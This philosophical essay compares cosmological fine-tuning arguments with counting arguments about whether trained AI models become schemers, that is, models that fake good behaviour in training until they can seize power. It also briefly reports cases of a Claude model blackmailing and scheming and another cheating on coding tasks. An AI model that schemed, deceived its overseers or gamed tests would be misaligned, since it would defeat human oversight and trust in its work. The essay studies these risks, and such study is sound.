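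The choice of variable can reverse the conclusion of the fine-tuning argument. Suppose, as before, that design has a prior probability of 1 percent and would produce life half the time. The probability of design then rises to 99.8 percent with the even spread over values, but only to 2.9 percent with the even spread over logarithms.

Using logarithms can also make life less probable. If life required a value between 999,990 and 1,000,000, the probability would be about 1 in 100,000 with the even spread over values and 1 in 1.4 million with the even spread over logarithms. But many of the most extreme fine-tuning figures come from comparing a small constant with a huge upper limit, and using logarithms makes those figures far less extreme. With an even spread of masses up to the Planck mass, the electron's mass had about 1 chance in 4 × 10²³ of suiting carbon. With an even spread of logarithms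 over the 50 factors of ten below the Planck mass, the chance would be about 1 in 1,900. The choice of 50 is also arbitrary, because a logarithmic scale never reaches zero and so needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

In *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, Barnes aims to make rigorous the claim that a life-permitting universe is extremely improbable. Bayesian methods make the calculation rigorous once someone has chosen a distribution, but they don't by themselves determine whether to spread probability evenly over a constant or over its logarithm. *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* more cautiously treats the degree of tuning as unsettled.

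### Three ways to divide up AI goals

Goals don't lie on a numerical scale, so the corresponding choice is how to partition the possibilities into non-overlapping classes. The simplest partition has two classes, models that scheme and models that don't. Another sorts models by motivation into Carlsmith's four types: training saints, misgeneralized models, models that value reward, and schemers. A third has a class for each thing a model might want. Byrnes suggests such a list in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. It begins with "aardvark" and "abacus", and the only safe entry is "helpfulness".

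Suppose that the list has 10,000 nouns and that a model would scheme if it wanted any of them except helpfulness. Suppose also that the model passes a test that clears 90 percent of non-schemers but only 10 percent of schemers. If each class in a partition is equally likely, the results are as follows:

| Partition | Number of classes | Probability of scheming | Probability after passing the test |
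|---|---|---|---|
| By outcome | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| By type of motivation | 4 | 25% | 3.6% |
| By thing wanted | 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Even a fairly good test leaves an enormous difference between the partitions. The list of nouns also depends on vocabulary. Helpfulness could mean doing what users ask, doing what would benefit them, or putting the public's interests before theirs. If we divided helpfulness into 10,000 such versions and left the other nouns undivided, the probability of scheming would fall to about 50 percent.

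The LessWrong essay on counting arguments, published on 22 May 2026, applies Bertrand's paradox to AI. It likens describing a future AI by its goals to describing a chord by its midpoint, because both replace a complicated thing with a simpler description. It also compares such descriptions to map projections. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, which is about 14 times larger.

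This analogy shows that a description can mislead, but also that better information could settle the matter. Greenland has a true area whichever map we use. Similarly, if developers repeated a training process many times with different random starting weights, a definite fraction of the resulting models would be schemers. We don't know that fraction, but it isn't arbitrary, and the paradox shows only that we can't find it from a list of goals.

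### Jaynes's symmetry requirement

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel distinguishes two strategies for resolving the chord paradox. One is to say that "at random" covers several different problems, each with its own answer. The other is to show that Bertrand's problem has a single answer, as the physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to do in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973).

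Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size, its exact position or the direction from which an observer looks at it. Jaynes concluded that if the problem has a definite answer, changing any of these must leave the answer the same. His derivation has three steps:

1. The direction of view makes no difference, so the probability of a midpoint can depend only on its distance from the centre.
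2. Size makes no difference either. A straw that crosses a small circle also crosses any larger circle around it, and both circles must show the same pattern of chords. The probability that a chord passes within a fraction x of the radius from the centre must then be x^q, for some positive number q. This excludes the answer 1/3, because (2/π) arcsin x does not have this form. The answer 1/2 corresponds to q = 1, and 1/4 to q = 2.
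3. A straw that crosses a circle will usually also cross a second circle that is slightly to one side. The two circles can show the same pattern only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a circle five inches wide. The chords from 128 successful tosses closely matched the predicted distribution of lengths. Jaynes argued that this was to be expected, because any other distribution would have to differ between neighbouring circles, and producing those differences would take more control than anyone tossing straws has.

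He thought that most writers on probability had been too quick to reject indifference. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell correctly predicted the viscosity and other properties of gases by treating certain arrangements of molecules as equally likely. This partly answers Belrose and Pope, who say the principle seems to work for coins and dice only because people design them to be fair. Nobody designed gas molecules, but their constant collisions mix up their motions, so here too a physical process helps explain why treating the arrangements as equally likely works.

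Drory argues that Jaynes's symmetries do not single out one answer, and derives all three of Bertrand's answers from them. The requirement that the circle's position make no difference means something different mathematically for each way of selecting chords. Jaynes's straws fall without regard to the circle, so a single straw can cross two neighbouring circles. If someone instead picks a point on the circle's edge and draws a line from it in a random direction, moving the circle moves the starting point too, so the two positions have no line in common to compare. Drory also describes a simple experiment that supports an answer other than Jaynes's. Jaynes's experiment with straws was therefore not independent evidence for 1/2, because his mathematics already described how straws are tossed.

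The symmetry requirement can favour using the logarithm of a physical constant as the variable. If the choice of units should make no difference, the ranges 1 to 10 and 10 to 100 must have the same probability, because making the unit ten times smaller turns values in the first range into values in the second. However, many constants in fine-tuning arguments are ratios, such as the electron's mass divided by the proton's, and have no units to change.

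Jaynes admitted that he didn't know how to apply his method to every problem. In one of his examples, a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. The answer is 1/2 if every proportion of wine is equally likely, but 1/3 if every ratio of water to wine is equally likely. He suspected that such problems leave so much unspecified that no answer can satisfy all the symmetries.

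For AI goals, symmetry can divide the total probability of scheming among the different schemer goals, but it doesn't determine that total. If we know nothing that distinguishes a model that wants paperclips from one that wants staples, we can swap the two words without changing the problem, so the two goals should be equally likely. But if training rewards gold coins, swapping "paperclips over all time" with "gold coins in this episode" would change the problem, so we can't use symmetry to compare their probabilities.

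Neural networks also have exact symmetries. If two units in the same layer are swapped along with all their connections, the network still computes the same function. This is a good reason to treat the weight settings before and after the swap as equally likely. But because the function stays the same, a swap never turns a schemer into a non-schemer, so the symmetry doesn't help us compare how likely schemers and non-schemers are.

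### Huemer's rule and goal realism

Another repair restricts which variables the principle of indifference applies to. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2009) proposes that we assign equal probabilities at the most explanatorily basic level. If one fact explains another, we should first spread probability over the possible explanations, then use it to calculate the probability of what they explain. Causes are more basic than their effects, and an object's parts more basic than the whole.

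In one of his examples, someone draws a marble from a bag of red, blue and green marbles, and switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. Treating "on" and "off" as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2 that the lamp is on. But the colour of the marble explains the state of the lamp, so we should treat the three colours as equally likely instead, which gives the correct probability of 1/3.

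In another example, Sue takes between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. The probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if all durations are equally likely, and 2/3 if all speeds are. Huemer chooses 2/3, because her speed explains how long the trip took.

Smithson admits that the rule doesn't settle every case, and he finds it unclear how to apply it to the cube factory. If a machine cuts blocks to a chosen length, length seems more basic. If it pours a chosen amount of metal into adjustable moulds, volume does. Van Fraassen doesn't say how his factory makes the cubes. The rule also doesn't help us choose between a physical constant and its logarithm, because they are two ways of writing the same fact, so neither explains the other.

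The rule does diagnose the overfitting parody well. Huemer considers a process that always produces either A or B. If every sequence of results is equally likely, then after 98 As in a row the probability of another A is still 1/2, because half of the sequences that begin this way continue with a B. If the process has a fixed chance of producing A, that chance explains the results, so Huemer spreads probability evenly over its possible values, which makes the probability of another A 99 percent. Counting all functions that fit a training set is like counting sequences, since it makes the training examples irrelevant to the unseen ones. A network's weights explain which function it computes, so under the rule we should not count functions.

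Smithson objects that the basic level still needs a partition. One possible law keeps the chance of an A fixed forever, and another keeps it fixed for 98 trials and then drops it to zero. Both laws predict the first 98 results equally well. If they began with equal probability, and no other law fits the results nearly as well, the probability of another A is only about 49.5 percent. A schemer resembles the law that changes, because its good behaviour in training doesn't distinguish it from a model that will go on behaving well. Most people would give the changing law a very low prior because a law of nature that changes after exactly 98 trials is strange. A schemer's change in behaviour would be less strange, since it would happen when the schemer had an opportunity to take power.

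Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, but they think many people who worry about scheming rely on something like it. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, the rule might allow indifference over goals while forbidding it over behaviour. The overfitting parody would then fail because it counts ways of behaving, but the counting argument for scheming would survive. Belrose and Pope reject goal realism, the view that goals are explanatorily basic. They associate it with a picture Carlsmith describes in his report, in which a model has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal the slot contains.

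The hospital planner and Fodor's frog illustrated two of their reasons for rejecting this picture. Another is that a separate engine is inefficient, because it has to keep information that is useless for the current goal in case some other goal needs it, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for the current one. Training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules. This point is strong for networks that do one job but weaker for general-purpose assistants, which must pursue whatever task a user gives them and so need much of this flexibility anyway. Even so, such an assistant need not have a slot for a final goal of its own.

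In a footnote, they add that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation, which they take as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive, since one might reduce goals directly to brain states. The argument also seems to get the order of explanation wrong in similar cases. If a fault in an engine changes, the car will run differently in some conditions, but the fault still explains how the car runs.

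Carlsmith replies that he has seen little reason to accept Huemer's rule, but that explicit goals do seem to explain human behaviour. For example, he would buy a ticket to New York because he wanted to go and understood that the ticket would get him there. If AI models plan as strategically as people do, he thinks their goals explain their behaviour in the same way. He agrees that if models have goals only in a much thinner sense, scheming becomes a far stranger hypothesis.

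This is a good defence of the claim that goals can explain behaviour, but the strict counting argument needs more than that. Huemer's rule applies to the most basic level of explanation, and a goal has explanations of its own. Someone may want to go to New York because a friend is getting married there. Likewise, a network's final weights explain its goal, and its starting weights, data and training method explain those final weights.

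Huemer illustrates the same point with an artificial brain that is in one of four million physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. He assigns equal probability to the physical states rather than to pain, pleasure and neutrality, so the probability of pain is 2.5 percent instead of a third. By the same reasoning, one should spread probability over the physical states of an AI system, or over whatever produced them, even if goal realism is true in the sense that Carlsmith defends. Carlsmith's reply therefore answers Belrose and Pope's objection to goal realism but doesn't justify assigning probabilities by counting goals.

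### Conclusions that hold under every reasonable measure

One could also avoid choosing a measure and accept only conclusions that hold under every reasonable measure. Bertrand's answers range from 1/4 to 1/2, so the probability that a random chord is longer than a side of the triangle is at most 1/2. For the constant between 1 and 1,000,000, both calculations give life a probability below 1/2, but this conclusion is much too weak for the fine-tuning argument.

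The hazy counting argument claims only that scheming deserves substantial weight. Whether partitions of AI goals support that claim depends on which partitions one considers reasonable. Those in the table all give scheming a probability of at least 25 percent before the test, but others give less. Carlsmith's three preconditions for scheming are that the model understands its training, has a goal beyond the episode, and expects reward now to bring power later. If each independently has an even chance of being met, the probability of scheming is at most 12.5 percent, and adding more preconditions would lower it further.

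Some people think different measures agree much more about how rare friendly goals are. A commenter on the May 2026 essay argues that minds that value human happiness are only a tiny share of possible minds under almost any measure, unless someone builds very specific information into the measure. In a discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, another commenter claims that most goals are misaligned under every measure that seems reasonable.

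The essay calls this "a counting argument about counting arguments". The criticism is correct if the claim is that most measures disfavour friendly goals. Reweighting the two groups turns each measure that gives friendly goals a share of one in a million into another that gives unfriendly goals that share. "Most measures" is therefore no better defined than "most goals".

The commenter's point about specific information is stronger. There is no reason for a measure that contains no information about people to favour what people value, just as there is no reason to expect a line from *Hamlet* in a random string. But developers put a great deal of specific information about people into AI systems, mostly through human text, as the commenter accepts. As an illustrative guess, they put the chance that a superintelligence would be friendly at practically zero for a random network, about 20 percent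 for one that began by learning from human data, and perhaps 50 percent after further training. On these numbers, one's estimate depends almost entirely on what one believes about training.

The author replies with an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small share would produce one with legs, and most would produce little more than a blob of brain. Yet evolution produced many intelligent animals with legs. An outcome can therefore be highly probable even if it makes up a tiny share of the possibilities, as long as the selection process favours it. The author adds that nobody knows how hard it is to create a process that reliably favours AI systems that don't kill people.

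The example of legs shows that a tiny share of the possibilities need not mean a tiny probability, but it is less reassuring about scheming. Natural selection could act directly on legs because they helped animals find food and escape predators. Training can act directly on helpful behaviour, but a schemer also behaves helpfully in training. The cases would be similar only if sincere motives earned more reward than insincere ones, or if training reached them more easily.

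Another reply, from the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, is that the claim about all reasonable measures would also rule out successful uses of deep learning. Language models trained to follow instructions on English examples can also follow them in other languages. A measure chosen without knowledge of this skill would presumably have given it a tiny share too. The models' success is good evidence that training often favours what developers want, at least where they can check the results.

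The May 2026 essay avoids assigning a probability when so little is known about the process. The commenter responds with a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does, settled in a world where the bettor is safe either way. Anyone who accepts it seems to have a probability in mind. But someone who cares only about expected money should accept if the probability of survival is above 1 in 100 billion, so accepting rules out almost no probabilities. The author accepts extreme bets and avoids those near even odds, which is consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

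### The murderer and the thousand rooms

Carlsmith thinks critics of indifference also need to explain the cases where it seems right. One is the town of 1,000 people with one murderer. Another is waking up in one of 1,000 white rooms. The probability of being in room 734 seems to be about one in a thousand, although nobody has mentioned a random draw.

Belrose answered that a detective cares about individual people, so our purposes give us a reason to divide the possibilities by person in the murder case, but no comparable way to divide up AI goals. Her example is a neural network that learns to predict murderers. With no information about the suspects, it would assign each the same probability, but she says this is only because its training score treats each person as a separate possibility.

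Purposes explain why a detective asks about individuals, but not why the probability that a particular resident is guilty is one in a thousand. Suppose a network were trained on many such towns to predict only whether one resident, chosen by someone who didn't know who was guilty, was the murderer. It would be scored on just two possibilities, yet it would learn to give a probability of about one in a thousand, not one in two, because that is how often the answer would be yes. And if purposes did determine the partition for AI, the natural one would be whether the model schemes, which gives a probability of 50 percent.

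Symmetry explains the two cases better. If we know only the residents' names, we could exchange any two without changing the problem, and the same is true of the room numbers. Demographic information breaks the symmetry between residents, which is why a good detective stops suspecting everyone equally. Schemer and non-schemer goals aren't interchangeable even at the start, because they have different relationships to what training rewards. So Belrose is right that the murder case doesn't justify spreading probability evenly over AI goals, but the reason is this lack of symmetry rather than what detectives care about.

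Carlsmith's hazy argument doesn't need an exactly even spread, and he accepts that in some versions of these cases a different way of dividing the possibilities would make a "hefty" probability wrong. Belrose instead suggests gathering whatever evidence there is and otherwise looking for the best explanation. This is good advice when one explanation fits the evidence better than the others, but scheming and sincerity can both explain the same good performance in training.

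## The choice of reference class and the fly on the wall

Before we can measure a set of possibilities, we have to decide which possibilities belong in it. This set is called the reference class, and it includes the actual outcome. In the example of Bob's dinner, the reference class was the restaurants in his city. We could count every restaurant in the world instead, but that would tell us little about where Bob ate if he never left the city. It is much less clear which values of the physical constants, or which AI goals, we should count.

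### One constant, all the constants or the laws

The narrowest reference class contains only physically possible universes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* explains that, on the standard view, other laws and constants are physically impossible by definition, so the actual ones have a probability of 1. The fine-tuning argument therefore needs a wider class that includes physically impossible universes.

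Most examples of fine-tuning change one constant and keep the others fixed. The physicist Victor Stenger objects that this ignores what happens when several constants change together. For example, galaxies could still form if the cosmological constant, which describes the energy of empty space, were a few orders of magnitude larger, but not if it were much larger than that. This limit is looser in universes where other numbers also differ, such as the ratio of ordinary matter to light.

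Such compensation doesn't necessarily make life more probable. Suppose two constants can each take any whole value from 1 to 1,000, and life requires them to differ by no more than 5. If we hold one constant at 500, 11 of the 1,000 values of the other permit life, or 1.1 percent. If we vary both, 10,970 of the million combinations permit life, which is still about 1.1 percent. For the real constants, the share depends on the physics. Barnes has reviewed studies that vary many constants together, and he thinks the life-permitting share is probably very small. The astrophysicist Fred Adams thinks the range of habitable universes is considerable.

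Predicting what would happen under different laws is harder. If the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, were about ten times weaker, the early universe would have made so much helium that there would be no long-lived, hydrogen-burning stars like the sun. But a universe with no weak force at all might be habitable if the other forces had suitable strengths. Someone who varied only the strength of the weak force would miss this possibility.

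In *Naturalism, Fine-Tuning, and Flies* (Internet Infidels, 2015), Aron Lucas argues that life-permitting universes could be rare among universes with our laws but common among all possible universes. Robin Collins accepts that current physics can't describe a universe whose strong nuclear force is 10^1,000 times stronger than ours. He varies the constants but keeps the form of the laws fixed, because otherwise no one could estimate what share of universes permits life. Lucas considers this choice a matter of convenience and quotes Collins's admission that it is unclear how much weight the resulting probabilities deserve.

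### Leslie's fly

In *Anthropic Prediction*, Leslie answers that we don't need to know what other laws would permit. Suppose a bullet hits a fly on a wall, and there are no other flies nearby. We would suspect that a marksman fired the bullet, or that many bullets are hitting the wall. Leslie says we need not ask whether distant parts of the wall are so thick with flies that almost any bullet landing there would hit one.

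The wall stands for the possible universes, and the flies are the universes that permit life. The area around the fly contains universes with the same fundamental physics as ours but different force strengths and particle masses. Leslie allows that this area may contain a few small groups of flies instead of one fly, since a change in electromagnetism might make up for a change in gravity.

The philosopher William Lane Craig uses the same story in Biola University's *Fine Tuning and Different Laws of Nature* to defend keeping the laws fixed. He argues that if the laws changed too, we wouldn't know what stronger or weaker gravity would do. He adds that a random bullet is far more likely to hit the blank area than the fly, whatever is on the rest of the wall.

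Craig is right about random bullets that land in this area, but the rest of the wall can still matter because it affects what a marksman would probably have hit. Suppose the wall has a million spots, each the size of a fly. A patch of 10,000 spots contains one fly, and every spot outside the patch has a fly. A random bullet that lands in the patch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the fly. If a marksman who never misses would also have shot into the patch, the hit multiplies the odds that the shooter was a marksman by 10,000.

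Suppose the marksman picked a target at random from all 990,001 flies on the wall. He would then hit the lone fly with probability 1 in 990,001, and a random bullet would hit it with probability 1 in a million. Because these probabilities are almost equal, the hit is practically no evidence for a marksman. A random bullet lands in the patch 1 percent of the time, but this marksman would almost never aim there. Landing in the patch therefore counts against the marksman about as strongly as hitting the fly there counts in favour.

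Leslie's comparison supports a marksman only if a marksman would have had some reason to shoot into the patch, such as a preference for isolated flies. Lewis (2015) raises this problem through a dialogue in *Flies and Fine-tuning*. One character, Debbie, can see, with reservations, why God would want a universe with life, but not why God would want a "bullseye" universe surrounded by lifeless ones. Her friend Charles suggests that God may have wanted to give a sign, but Debbie thinks this suggestion creates many problems of its own.

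The comparison is easier to defend if the bullet could not have landed outside the patch. This fits Leslie's other explanation, that there are many universes. In one mechanism he describes, certain fields settled at random into different values in different regions as the early universe cooled. Each region got its own force strengths and particle masses, but the fundamental laws were the same everywhere. If a mechanism like this produced our universe, it could only have produced universes inside the patch, so flies elsewhere on the wall are irrelevant. A designer who was free to choose the laws could also have produced universes outside the patch.

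### The edge of the patch

The size of the patch is also a choice, and it affects the result just as the upper limit on a constant does. In *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (2012), Barnes warns against plotting only the neighbourhood of the life-permitting values, which can make them seem to fill a large part of the possibilities. He calls this the "Cheap-Binoculars Fallacy", after the idea that nobody needs expensive binoculars because one can simply stand closer.

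Manson (2000), in *There is no adequate definition of 'fine-tuned for life'*, rejects three definitions of fine-tuning, including Leslie's. He objects that the story of the fly "illicitly imports a perspective". We know how big flies are and how big we are, so we can judge how much bare wall is a lot, but possible physical constants have no such natural scale.

Lucas adds that we also know flies rarely cover whole walls, so we expect the rest of the wall to be mostly bare even if we can see only part of it. Nobody has similar experience of universes with other laws. Collins compares his method to medical trials that test vitamins on doctors and nurses, who are easy to follow for a long time. Researchers apply the results to everyone because they have no reason to think that doctors and nurses are unusual in any relevant way. Lucas answers that researchers have a positive reason to generalize,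 since all humans share the same basic biology.

This is a serious problem for Collins if he treats the universes we can assess as a sample of all the others. Leslie doesn't use the patch as a sample, so he can ignore what the rest of the wall looks like, but only if he can explain why the bullet would land in the patch.

### A designer's options

The same difficulty affects the probability that a designer would make a universe like ours. Some defenders of the fine-tuning argument suppose, as a concession to sceptics, that this probability is only one in a billion. If the probability of life by chance is 1 in 10¹³⁶, as Barnes estimates, life is still 10¹²⁷ times as probable given a designer.

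In *How not to be generous to fine-tuning sceptics* (2018), Manson argues that this concession is not generous. An all-powerful designer could create minds without bodies, or keep living things alive by miracle in a universe whose laws would otherwise kill them. Universes where physical life evolves under finely tuned laws may be a tiny share of these options. We don't know how many options there are, so we can't say whether one in a billion is too low or far too high.

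However, this objection counts a designer's options without considering what the designer might want. Barnes points out that, like the objection about infinite ranges, it can prove too much, since it would also reject the evidence for design if the stars rearranged themselves to spell out a Christian creed. But a God would plausibly want to communicate a creed, and it takes a further argument to show that a God would want finely tuned constants.

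Defenders usually make the moral argument that life is good and a good designer would want it. This creates a tension for believers who answer the problem of evil by saying that humans have little insight into what God would do, because the usual fine-tuning argument relies on such insight. Boyce (2026) discusses this tension in *Sceptical theists can endorse the fine-tuning argument* and argues that these believers can still accept the argument.

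### The space of possible minds

In discussions of AI, the largest reference class is the set of all possible minds, which Yudkowsky maps in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). All humans fit into a tiny dot on the map. Larger regions around the dot contain enhanced humans and whatever they might grow into, and the rest contains even stranger minds. Yudkowsky argues that humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, whereas two AI designs might have less in common than a human and a petunia.

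He also considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. A claim about all of these minds has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. He concludes that one should not say that all minds do something, or that none do. This applies equally to the claims that every AI would scheme and that none would. The argument doesn't show what share of possible minds would scheme, let alone what share of the minds that people build.

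Gyges objects that minds in general do not exist for any practical purpose, and that only those within reach of existing data and systems matter. A commenter had already asked about the much smaller set of AIs that humans could invent in the near future when MinibearRex (2012) reopened discussion of Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong. Today's language models might form a natural class by Yudkowsky's own standard, since they have similar architectures and learn from much of the same human text.

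### Many motives for being nice

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make a narrower argument in connection with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the passage. Developers train a language model until it says it is friendly, so that statement is little evidence of what it wants. Many possible goals could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role in some situations. Yudkowsky and Soares think most of these goals would have terrible results if the AI pursued them hard enough.

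Like Carlsmith's strict counting argument, this one counts only goals that fit the model's behaviour in training. But its conclusion is broader, because an AI that enjoys playing a friendly role isn't necessarily scheming. It may sincerely want to play the role, and could still cause a disaster later because what it wants differs from what people want.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply that we could say the same about anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies may be generous or planning to poison everyone, and one could say that most possible goals related to sharing cookies aren't generous. Barnett and colleagues consider such a plot implausible without specific evidence, and they think the same about scheming by AI models that behave well.

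We trust the coworker because we know a lot about people who bring food to work, and hardly any of them are poisoners. We rely on that frequency instead of counting possible motives, however many of them are sinister. But nobody has established why a large number of AI models behave well, so we have no comparable frequency for them.

The two sides also disagree about which familiar process AI training resembles. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, whose results, such as humans' enjoyment of ice cream, are hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues think human learning is a better comparison, because SGD and learning in the brain both adjust the network that produces behaviour, whereas evolution acts only on genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life. They add that people raised in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will reliably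 come to think so too.

Human learning seems closer in this respect. But children also learn to profess rules they break when nobody is watching, so the comparison doesn't rule out insincerity.

### Four reference classes for AI

The choice of reference class determines what a count can show about scheming. The last class in this table starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict human text.

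| Reference class | What we know about the share that schemes |
|---|---|
| All describable minds | The class is infinite, so there is no definite share without a way to weight its members |
| All weight settings of one network | Almost certainly tiny, because nearly all settings produce useless output; the share with good motives is tiny for the same reason |
| Settings that fit the training data | Definite but unknown; the strict counting argument implies that it is large |
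| Settings that training reaches from a pretrained model | Unknown; repeated training runs could reveal how often schemers result, if researchers could recognize them |

*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as software and proves that there are infinitely many. Most of them have never been trained and cannot be schemers in the strict sense, so we would have to ask which of them would scheme if someone trained them.

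Researchers can sample a single network's weight settings to measure how many generalize, but measuring how many scheme would be much harder. The share of schemers in one reference class may also be a poor guide to the share in another. Suppose a network has a trillion possible settings, of which a million fit the training data. If 900,000 of that million are schemers and no other settings are, then schemers are fewer than one in a million of all settings but 90 percent of those that fit the data.

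Suppose also that training from a certain pretrained model can reach only 1,000 of the million settings. If these were a random sample, about 900 would be schemers. But training reaches them all from the same starting point, so they may be very unrepresentative, and anywhere from none to all 1,000 could be schemers.

The case for a local comparison is stronger for AI training than for cosmology. Nobody knows whether a designer of the universe had to use our laws of physics, but developers know which pretrained model they started from and can calculate how each step of training changes it.

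Even so, the local class has no clear boundary, because longer training may take a model further from where it started. If we counted only models that closely resemble today's well-behaved assistants, sincerity would look almost certain, but we would be making the mistake Barnes illustrates with his binoculars example. Gyges finds it hard to see how small steps could suddenly go very wrong, unless researchers badly misjudge how large a step they have taken or how well they understand their existing systems.

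### What a model can learn from human text

A local comparison doesn't necessarily favour optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares cite several cases of bad behaviour by AI models as evidence that these systems have alien drives. The cases include blackmail and scheming by the language model Claude Opus 4, and regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human behaviours, so human drives explain them better than alien drives do.

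This reply supports the smaller reference class, but it also explains how a trained model could come to scheme. People sometimes hide their aims from those in charge until they have enough power to act on them, and human text contains many examples. Barnett and colleagues find the comparison reassuring because most people, and most chatbots in use in 2025, did not behave in the ways on the list. But schemers would also behave well in ordinary use, so this is weak evidence about scheming. A commenter on their essay adds that even a human who became superintelligent would be very dangerous, since people's preferences differ and are often selfish.

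Some dangers may even be more common among minds with nearly human values than among all possible minds. An AI with no interest in people would have no reason to torture them. Another commenter in the 2012 discussion argued that an AI that tortured people would probably result from a deliberate choice, or from a small error in an attempt to build a friendly AI.

We also can't settle the matter by measuring how much human text is cooperative and how much is deceitful. That text includes honest employees who tell their managers about mistakes, and courtiers who flatter a king until they can replace him. Even if the employees outnumbered the courtiers by a hundred to one, a model that had learned both patterns might act like the courtiers once it was in a position like theirs.

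## The firing squad, the fishing net and evidence filtered by selection

A reference class can contain possibilities that nobody could observe, such as lifeless universes. Some critics of the fine-tuning argument conclude that a life-permitting universe is no evidence for a designer, because we could not have found ourselves in any other kind. An AI model's good behaviour in training may seem uninformative for a similar reason, since developers don't keep models that behave badly.

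### Eddington's net

In 1939 the astronomer Arthur Eddington described a man who studies sea life using a net with a two-inch mesh. Everything he catches is more than two inches long, so he concludes that no sea creature is smaller. But his catch would have looked the same no matter how many small fish there were.

The philosopher Elliott Sober uses this story to compare the hypothesis that all the fish in a lake are large with the hypothesis that only half are. Suppose someone catches ten fish, all of them large. If the net catches fish of every size equally well, the probability of this catch is 1 on the first hypothesis and 1/1,024 on the second, so the catch strongly favours the first. If small fish slip through the net, the probability is 1 on both hypotheses, so the catch favours neither. Such a net produces an observation selection effect, meaning that the method of observation limits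 what one could have observed.

Sober argues that our own existence works like the net. Anyone who observes the physical constants must observe values that permit life, whether a designer or chance produced them, so the likelihood of that observation is 1 under both hypotheses. In the earlier example, life raised the probability of design from 1 percent to about 83 percent. Under Sober's analysis, it would stay at 1 percent.

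### The prisoner who survives

Leslie and the philosopher Richard Swinburne reply that this reasoning would forbid inferences that are obviously correct. In Leslie's story, a firing squad of expert marksmen shoots at a prisoner and they all miss. The prisoner has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit him.

If twelve marksmen each miss by accident 1 percent of the time, independently of one another, the probability that they all miss by accident is 1 in 10²⁴. Even if the prisoner had put the chance of a plot to spare him at only one in a million, the odds in favour of a plot are about 10¹⁸ to 1 after they all miss.

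Swinburne's version replaces the marksmen with a machine that draws one card from each of ten shuffled packs. The machine will blow up a kidnapped man unless all ten cards are the ace of hearts, and the probability of that in a fair draw is about 1 in 1.4 × 10¹⁷. The man will survive to see the cards only if they are all aces of hearts, but seeing them should still make him doubt that the draw was fair.

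Sober at first answered that a selection effect also applies to the prisoner's survival. A bystander, who would have seen either outcome, can use the likelihoods to conclude that the marksmen missed on purpose. The prisoner can't, although he may reach the same conclusion from other things he knows about firing squads. This answer is hard to accept because, if the bystander told the prisoner what had happened, the prisoner would presumably be entitled to believe the bystander's conclusion, even though he would have learned nothing new.

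Jonathan Weisberg argues in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) that Sober confuses background information with evidence. In the fishing example, the size of the mesh is a fact about how the man collects fish, which he can know before he catches any. In the firing squad example, survival is the outcome the prisoner wants to explain. If he includes it in the background, its probability becomes 1 on every hypothesis, and no outcome that someone's survival depended on could be evidence of anything.

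Sober later gave a different answer, based on time. The prisoner was alive before the shots, so he can take that as background and ask how probable it was that he would survive them. We can't do the same for the constants, because nobody was alive before they had their values. Sober allows that the argument might be different if chance could change the constants from moment to moment, since our continued survival would then need explaining.

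Timing does not seem to matter, however. Suppose a clinic decides to thaw a frozen embryo only if Swinburne's machine draws ten aces of hearts. The woman who grows from that embryo could not observe anything before the draw. If she learns how the clinic decided, she has as much reason as the kidnapped man to suspect that someone fixed the cards.

Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, avoids the problem by using different evidence, namely that only a very narrow range of values for the constants permits life. Our existence guarantees that the constants permit life, but not that this range is narrow. Physicists could have discovered that a wide range permits life, and many expected to. Fumagalli cites Sober himself as accepting, in 2019, that selection effects do not undermine the observation that the range is narrow. It is still disputed whether this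 observation adds anything to the case for a designer once we know that life exists.

### Whether strict laws are further evidence

Weisberg argued in 2010 that fine-tuning adds nothing to the case for design. In this debate, laws are called strict if only a tiny share of the possible constants and starting conditions permits life under them. A designer who wanted life could have used lax laws instead, and Weisberg saw no reason to assume that a designer would prefer strict ones. Roger White replied in *What fine-tuning's got to do with it* (2011) that the assumptions Weisberg had granted already made fine-tuning relevant. Bradley (2012), in *Weisberg on Design*, defended an argument in which the existence of life supports design, but only given fine-tuning.

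In *Splitting the (In)Difference*, Dorst and Dorst trace the disagreement between Weisberg and White to two ways of applying the principle of indifference. They assume that a designer is certain to make life and that chance makes all possible universes equally likely. These assumptions leave open how to spread probability over the universes a designer might make.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible universes with strict laws, of which one permits life, and 1,000 with lax laws, of which 999 permit life. If chance produced a universe with life, the probability that its laws are strict is 1 in 1,000.

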